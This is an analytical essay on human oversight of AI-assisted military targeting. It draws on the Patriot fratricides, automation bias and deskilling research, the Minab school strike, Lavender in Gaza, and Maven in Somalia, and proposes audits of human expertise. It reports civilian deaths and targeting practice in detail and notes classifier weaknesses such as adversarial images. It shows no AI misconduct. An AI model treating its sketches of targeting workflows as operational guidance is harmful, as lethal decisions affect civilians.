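Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, otherwise judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Army Research Laboratory counted the two allied aircraft as well, which gave 11 engagements and a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of opportunities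 to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks that would leave little time to question the software. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces this partly to the 1991 Gulf War. He recalls that the Army came out of that war overconfident in the automatic mode, then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer was much less likely to confuse a missile with a friendly aircraft.

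Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had permission to fire in self-defence. They had little information to contradict the label. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in exercises, and Patriot batteries often had weak links to other units. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

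After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so crews kept their launchers on standby. Then electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to display a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired. There was no missile in the area the interceptor searched, and it locked on to the F-18 and destroyed it. The human check that commanders had added failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, what his order would make the system do.

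An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley isn't neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, but the Defense Science Board also identified the training and the automatic procedure as part of the problem.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. He thinks an automated system is in practice fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained.

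The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and began using incidents like those in Iraq to teach operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army hadn't lengthened training much, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley doesn't think crews should distrust the machine in general, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that intervenes too much.

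### Losing the skill

A Patriot operator needs to know what ordinary air traffic looks like to doubt that a track is a missile. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied". The Army's choice of training caused this loss, but automation can have the same effect by taking away practice.

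In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong. This requires more skill than normal running, but she has had less practice because the machine does the normal work. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

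The same could happen to targeting staff. The analyst learned what compounds look like by watching them for two years. If software does most of the watching, she may remain a good approver for some time, but her replacement may never learn what an ordinary yard looks like. An evaluation in the first few years could therefore overstate how effective human approval will be later.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors detected growths less often in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using it to help spot them. The software marks suspicious areas on live video, much as Maven puts boxes around vehicles. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth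 that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

The fall of six percentage points is large, but it may not all be due to lost skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it. The doctors may also have paid less attention when the marks weren't there, without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

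The result applies best to analysts who search video for objects, since they do similar work. It is weaker evidence about approvers who judge whether a compound is a weapons store. The doctors had a skill to lose because they can send tissue to a laboratory and learn whether they were right. An approver who never finds out what was in the compounds may not have acquired one. But the doctors still steered the camera and examined every patient. An approver who sees only summaries gets less practice than they did, so if she has a skill, she could lose more of it.

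### What US policy requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every target. The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's list of the main requirements, people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive calls for training and realistic testing, but it doesn't set a minimum time for approving a target or specify what the approver must see.

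The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it therefore doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. On their reading, the directive covers the drone that strikes the workshop but not the software that put the workshop on the list, although the law of war still applies to the strike.

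The policy may be about to change. The White House's deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Cove, an Australian Army website, still gave that text's wording as US policy in 2026. Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump told the military in June to adopt AI faster. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine and expects AI to play a larger part in choosing targets. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

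Under the directive's 2023 wording, an officer who spends 20 seconds looking at a yellow box and a score is exercising some level of human judgement. The directive leaves commanders to decide whether that level is appropriate when the building in the box might be a carpenter's workshop.

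## What AI-assisted strikes show

An approver with 20 seconds for each building has to rely on how the database lists it. The US military's target database still listed the primary school in Minab as a military building when American missiles destroyed it on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the public account of how this happened comes almost entirely from inference and from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

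### The Minab school

At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced that schools were closing. In an Associated Press account published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a father who lived nearby went straight to the school for his ten-year-old son. He offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. About ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions. Just Security estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school at the time.

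Death tolls vary, and the reported number of children killed has fallen since the first reports. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, while a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer put the total at 175 or more. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed in its September investigation. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and calls the strike one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

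The US government has confirmed very little on the record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was investigating. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs the campaign, declined to say whether AI had played a part. Unnamed officials told reporters that month that a preliminary inquiry had found US forces probably responsible, and that Centcom had set the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The investigators' report reportedly reached senior Pentagon officials in April. In September a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. It had not been released as of 26 November.

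CNN's sources said intelligence analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a notable strike to establish what happened, but nobody had ordered that review for this one by early July, according to CNN's report on KEYT. So even for a strike this well known, staff may not have received the feedback people need to learn from a mistake.

### The analyst's note

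*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's investigation, which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It reports that the wall between the school and the naval base was one sign of a change, and that a 2018 satellite image showed others, namely bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had also been online for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

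According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

A person had therefore recognised the cue and written it down, but the note was still lost. In the workshop example, this would be a loss at the fusion step, where the analyst's note should have joined the rest of the site's record. No algorithm discarded the note, and it could have been lost the same way in a war without AI. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

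A football pitch, like the wall, is easy to name, so Minab is mainly evidence of what can happen to a cue after someone has named it. Klein's interviewers helped nurses put their doubts into words, but that achieves little if the doubts are recorded where no approver will look. The analyst's wording of the note isn't public, and "possible change of use" would have been easier to overlook than "this is a school". A U.S. senator asked the Pentagon in a letter what formal procedures analysts have for raising a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards.

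The common explanation that the US worked from old pictures is incomplete. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then, a satellite image had already shown the pitch and the playground. If both dates are right, the pictures on file may well have shown a school to anyone who studied them, and it was the label that was out of date. The Decoder reports that the site was labelled a naval facility, while Newser, summarising the Washington Post, reports that it was labelled a factory.

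### Old data, staff cuts, haste and software

Old data is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in every detailed account since March. But three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Doctrine also makes target vetting optional, although it is one of the most relevant checks. In vetting, staff confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone started this process before the strikes on Iran, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting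 career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military was already short of people who might doubt a target when Maven was only starting.

Cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm may have removed another chance to catch the error. Erfan reports that the Pentagon cut these staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 across the department, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. One former official told TribLive that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

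The cuts came too late to explain why the database entry stayed wrong from 2019 onwards, but they could help explain why nobody corrected it in 2026. Centcom struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At an hour per target, ten people would have needed about two and a half working weeks to review them all, and one person about six months. Even ten people would have had to start before the order for such a large assault, which came only in the last days of February.

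That order left everyone else short of time too. Staff used to need hours to build and vet target lists, and with Maven's help they needed minutes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that staff had reportedly put hundreds of new locations on lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. But the time reviewers had may have mattered less than the material they were given. With a clear, recent satellite picture, someone could probably have spotted a football pitch in under a minute. Earlier reviewers presumably had more time, yet they kept the school on the list for years.

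The part AI played is the least certain. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but they were describing the campaign as a whole. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. On that basis, almost any mistake in the campaign would count as AI-assisted, whether or not the software contributed to it.

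Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran, and that the cause was probably a common kind of human error. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the naval compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images. If so, no program was needed to find it, and human reviewers should have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike.

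Bloomberg reported that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. If that expectation led them to check less carefully, they made an omission error, as Skitka's students did when their computer aid missed an event. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have relied on a check that Palantir never thought it was providing.

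The Asser Institute's legal analysis *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the error was preventable because such systems include functions to flag the age of data. This is an inference from what the systems can do, not a finding about how Maven was set up that day.

Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg describes staff waiting for a warning that never came, while CNN describes repeated warnings that officials bypassed. The warnings may have come from a different program, or there may have been so many that people had stopped reading them. The military needs better software if the warning was missing, but a rule that somebody must respond if warnings were ignored. The unreleased report might show which account is right.

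For now, the missing link between databases best explains what happened to the analyst's cue. Haste and the shortage of staff help explain why nobody noticed it again. Reliance on AI may have made people more willing to skip a second check, but by then people had already reviewed the false entry several times without correcting it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies what the military already does can speed up that kind of error.

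### Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers say that software proposed targets in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six unnamed officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

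One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. Women don't serve in the armed groups' military wings, so a woman's name or voice meant the program had made a mistake. By this account, the army allowed wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct.

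If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. But the check was only as reliable as the intelligence that staff used for it. The error rate probably also changed over time. Officers told Abraham that the army sometimes used a broader definition of an operative, which led the program to mark police and civil defence workers too.

Checking that each target is a man would catch few of these errors, because a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a fighter would pass. If a quarter of the 3,700 mistaken entries were women, which is a guess, the check would remove 925 names and leave 2,775 mistaken entries among 36,075, lowering the error rate from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

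The officers described another type of error, in which a man was misidentified because he was using a fighter's old phone. A relative who knew about the phone could have cleared him at once. That fact would have been a broken-leg cue, but an officer with a name, a score and 20 seconds had no way to learn of it.

The software didn't force anyone to work that fast. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the list would take about 12,300 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for 60 officers. Whether to assign 60 officers to this for a month is a decision about priorities, and an army at war might reasonably think it couldn't spare them.

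The Israeli military disputes the account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it is lawful. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since a program that cross-references sources could also produce a score. The more important dispute is about what officers did, and an order to examine every target doesn't establish that they obeyed it.

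Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account but does not confirm the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, at the start of the war, Israel had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. It also found that the military often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. Looser rules could have caused many civilian deaths even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

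In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that, as of May, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. The military called the figures incorrect. Even if they are correct, they can't be used to calculate an error rate for Lavender, because the dead include families who were at home with a correctly identified fighter, people killed in strikes that didn't involve the program, and possibly fighters whom Israel couldn't name.

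The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment were warier of software than the officers Abraham describes. But those officers were working through a list of thousands in the first weeks of a war, and their commanders wanted targets.

### The car in Barisha

During the 2019 al-Baghdadi raid, Maven detected a car driving through the Syrian village of Barisha. Nobody had noticed it, possibly because most of the American surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The ground commander then called in an attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

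The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were returning from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The evidence about who was in the car therefore consists of one survivor's account and an official denial.

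If Barakat's account is true, the detection was correct and the mistake was in deciding what the car was doing there. Farm workers drive home late during the olive harvest, and someone who knew the village might have thought of that. But the crew had not been watching the car before the alert, so they may have known little about where it had come from. They also couldn't wait long to find out, because the car might have been carrying fighters towards the raid.

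When a program finds more vehicles, commanders have more hurried decisions to make. Without Maven, the crew would probably have missed the car and the men would have got home, though on another night the same detection might have saved the raiding party.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single strikes can't show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, tried a broader comparison. It counted strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The first two rows and the last row below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the findings. The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

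| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

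The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). With numbers this small, a gap of six or seven percentage points would not be unusual even if nothing about the strikes had changed.

US policy changed in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without new software. The March order came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes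 under the looser rule.

Maven may still have contributed, because its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes. Shabibi, who carried out the analysis, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, though he acknowledges that other factors were involved. The comparison can't rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while looser rules made them more dangerous. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

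The death counts are uncertain. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, but the minimums for the two periods in the new comparison add up to 104, not 91. The older range covers only strikes that the US declared or probably carried out, so the new count presumably includes some strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

Official figures for civilian deaths are far lower. In 2019, US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

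A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same place and months that didn't, but the military may not have the records for it. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars (2026) believes this is the first civilian death that the US has acknowledged from an AI-assisted strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a specific airstrike.

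## Ways to restore the missing cues

A computer program has detected signs of infection that neonatal nurses, who are often cited as an example of expert intuition, were missing. Software might therefore detect some of the cues in targeting too, if it can learn the right ones.

### A heart monitor for newborns

A healthy baby's heart constantly speeds up and slows down a little. In the hours before an infection becomes obvious, a premature baby's heart rate tends to vary less, apart from occasional brief slowdowns. Nurses can't easily see this on a monitor that shows a single number. Randall Moorman and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a program that turns this pattern into a score estimating how much more likely than average the baby is to develop a serious infection in the next day.

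Their trial, published in 2011, covered 3,003 very small babies in nine intensive care units. The program monitored every baby, but staff saw the score for only half of them, chosen at random. Nobody told staff how to respond to a high score. Of the babies whose scores staff could see, 8.1 per cent died, compared with 10.2 per cent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies. A later analysis of the trial found that, among babies who had a bloodstream infection, 11.8 per cent died within 30 days of it when staff could see the score, compared with 19.6 per cent when they couldn't.

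This is good evidence, though not conclusive. The trial's planned main outcome was the number of days a baby was alive and off a ventilator, rather than deaths, and the small improvement in it could have been due to chance. The fall in deaths only just reached statistical significance, and some of the program's developers helped run the trial.

The program used a cue that people can hardly perceive instead of the nurses' cues. Staff still made the decision, so the trial can't show how well the program would do alone. Its developers also had a great advantage over anyone building a similar program for weapons stores, because they could confirm with a blood test which babies had been infected.

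### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The classifier in the workshop example had to label a window frame as a weapons crate, a ladder or a stretcher. Engineers have tried several ways to make such a program flag objects it doesn't recognise.

The simplest way is to treat an image as suspect when the classifier's highest probability for any label is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that this catches some unfamiliar images, but it misses those that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, and a leading classifier labelled them as everyday objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

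Another method reduces each image to a list of numbers and flags any image whose list is far from those of the training images. A third trains a model to estimate how likely an image is. However, in 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

All these methods need a cut-off, so they produce false alarms. Suppose a program draws 10,000 boxes in a day, 100 of them around unfamiliar objects. If the detector flags 95 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and 10 per cent of the rest, staff would get 95 correct flags and 990 false ones.

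In Ukraine, such a detector might have warned staff not to trust scores for tanks in snow. It would probably not help with the workshop, where the anomaly is that a supposed weapons store has no guard. The truck, men and crates in the yard are all things the program has processed thousands of times.

### Asking a model what doesn't fit

Models that accept both pictures and text are better suited to this problem, because they have learned a lot about which things usually appear together. An approver could give one the video and ask what she should expect to see at a weapons store that isn't visible here. The answer would presumably include a guard, so the approver could read that one was missing.

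Two 2025 studies suggest how this might go wrong. Xi Jiang and colleagues built MMAD, a test of nearly 40,000 questions about faults in pictures of manufactured goods. The best model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered about 75 per cent correctly. An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to a well-known logo, and asked leading models to count. The models averaged about 17 per cent correct, and often erred by giving the number for the unaltered image.

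Models have improved enormously since then, so neither score shows what the best ones can do in late 2026. But the counting error is worth testing for in any model used for targeting, because it resembles scenario fulfilment on the Vincennes. Staff could show a model the same yard with and without the words "suspected weapons store" and check whether the unguarded road appears in both answers.

Even a model that passes will need data on what is normal in the district, perhaps from earlier weeks of video or a register of businesses. If staff ask a model to find something odd, it will probably flag something at every compound, so its false alarm rate is as important as its hit rate.

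### Changes to Maven after Minab

The US military has reportedly begun to use software in this way. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says Palantir and the military have changed Maven in dozens of ways since the Minab strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir, quoted by Erfan, says the new functions look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for errors that human reviewers missed.

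Central Command also now uses more open-source intelligence to learn about civilian activity near a target, and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. For Minab, an online search might have been enough to identify the school, since it had a website.

The software check may also come earlier than before. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would commonly send the target for computer-vision review, in which software compares satellite images for changes. If the new functions run on every target, they could catch errors even when no reviewer has noticed an anomaly.

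But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If a school remains listed there as a naval facility, Maven has to flag the same mistake every time the target comes up, and anyone who uses the database without Maven gets no warning. There are no public figures for how many wrong targets the new functions flag, or how many valid targets they flag by mistake. Staff could test this by adding known schools and clinics to the list under false labels.

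Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". The Pentagon might have asked for them under a programme that the Trump administration ended in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme's 2022 strategy, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack.

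### Broken legs

Software that misses a cue does little harm if a person can supply it. Paul Meehl, whose review started the debate over clinicians and formulas, gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would then disregard the equation's prediction.

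The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, but this one is almost enough to determine the answer. A neighbour's knowledge that the compound belongs to a carpenter would be a similar cue.

But people can mistake much weaker reasons for broken legs. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer 90 per cent of the time, overruling it improves accuracy only when more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. Almost every case has some unusual detail, and a person who never learns how earlier exceptions turned out has no reason to become more selective.

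Bail decisions provide a large real-world test. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They reported in 2023 that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent, who beat the algorithm, seemed more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

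Averaging the results of all the judges would have hidden the good ones. A military that tested its analysts only as a group could make the same mistake. It could then remove a few talented analysts, or let everyone overrule the software because a few are good at it.

### Auditing for expertise

Comparing an analyst's accuracy with a program's won't show whether she adds anything. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with an outcome Y that depends on two things:

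Y = X + U + noise.

The program uses only X, but uses it precisely. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is high or low, and her judgments also contain some noise. In one reported example of such noise, judges gave young offenders longer sentences after a local football team's unexpected losses. The program can easily be more accurate, but the expert still knows something about U that no program could learn from X.

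Their test therefore looks at cases the program can't tell apart, and asks whether the expert's judgements still track the outcome. In symbols, the hypothesis to reject is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that once the inputs X are known, the expert's judgement Ŷ carries no further information about Y. Applied to compounds, the test would go like this:

1. Collect past cases, each with the program's inputs, the analyst's judgement and what was really there.
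2. Pair up compounds whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count the analyst's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the analyst's two judgements. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat the fourth step perhaps a thousand times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

If the analyst knows only what the program knows, shuffling her two judgements between the compounds won't make them less accurate on average. If shuffling nearly always makes them less accurate, she is using information the program doesn't have.

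Suppose there are 100 pairs. In 85 of them, swapping changes nothing, because both compounds turned out to be the same or the analyst judged them the same. In each of the other 15, one compound was a weapons store, the other wasn't, and she doubted exactly one. If she doubted the one that wasn't a store in 12 of the 15, she has probably noticed something, even if the program has a better record overall, because coin tosses would do that well less than 2 per cent of the time.

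Alur and colleagues tried the test on emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut. A common risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors. But among patients with similar inputs, the doctors were still more likely to admit those who needed a hospital bed, which is strong evidence that they were using information the score lacked. A follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), looked for the cases where human judgement helps, and found that in one X-ray task these cases made up nearly 30 per cent of patients.

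The test depends on close matches. If the analyst tends to doubt compounds with fewer trucks, and the paired compounds differ slightly in trucks, she may seem to have extra information when she is only counting trucks. Alur and colleagues show that the chance of a false positive is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen significance level, L the number of pairs, K the number of shuffles, and ε a measure of how badly matched the worst pair is. With α at 5 per cent, 100 pairs, 999 shuffles and an ε of just 0.001, the limit is already about 15 per cent. More pairs make real expertise easier to detect, but they also force the researcher to accept worse matches.

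A positive result also doesn't show which cue the doctors used. They may have had a tacit sense of who looked ill, or the patients may have told them something the score didn't include.

### The records a military would need

A hospital can follow up the patients it sends home. To run this audit, a military would need to find out what was in the compounds it struck and in at least a random sample of those it decided not to strike. It would also need the program's inputs at the time, and the analyst's judgement from before she saw the program's score, which might have influenced her. Whoever determines what was in the compounds shouldn't rely on the program or the analyst.

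The two imaginary reviewers from the earlier list of 1,000 targets show how many cases this might take. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong and staff can pair all 1,000, about 20 of the 500 pairs will contain one wrong target and one sound one. The better reviewer, who flags 60 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of sound ones, would flag exactly one target in about 12 of those pairs. It would nearly always be the wrong one, which would be convincing evidence of skill. The weaker reviewer, who flags 20 per cent of wrong targets, would flag exactly one in only four or five pairs, too few to distinguish her from someone guessing.

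A thousand verified targets is therefore a reasonable start, and the US struck more than that on the first day of the Iran war. But the published records are of little use for this purpose. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, not counting people killed on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A count of deaths doesn't show which targets were wrong, because a strike on a real weapons store can kill the neighbours, and a mistaken strike on a workshop at night may kill nobody. The military's reply to Airwars also suggests that it doesn't always know which strikes used AI.

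Lewis is less concerned with whether a human or a machine decides than with "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", which he told O'Connor matters most. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no US rule requires a pause and an independent audit even after grave civilian harm.

### Knowledge that changes the decision

An analyst can pass the audit and still make no difference. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that such audits measure whether an expert knows more than a program, when what counts is whether her knowledge would change the action. They define the value of her judgement in a given case as

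V(b′) − r_a · b′,

where b′ is the belief after hearing from her, V(b′) is the expected value of the best action given that belief, and the second term is the expected value of the action the program alone would have chosen. If the two actions are the same, her judgement is worth nothing in that case.

Suppose a program gives a target a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If the analyst doubts the target, the chance falls to 85 per cent, and if she doesn't, it rises to 92. Whether to strike depends on how much worse it is to hit a wrong target than to leave a sound one alone.

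| Harm of a wrong strike, compared with missing a sound target | Chance of being sound needed to strike | Program alone (90%) | Analyst doubts it (85%) | Analyst doesn't doubt it (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as bad | 80% | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| 7 times as bad | 87.5% | Strike | Don't strike | Strike |
| 20 times as bad | 95.2% | Don't strike | Don't strike | Don't strike |

The analyst knows exactly as much in every row, but she changes the decision only in the middle one.

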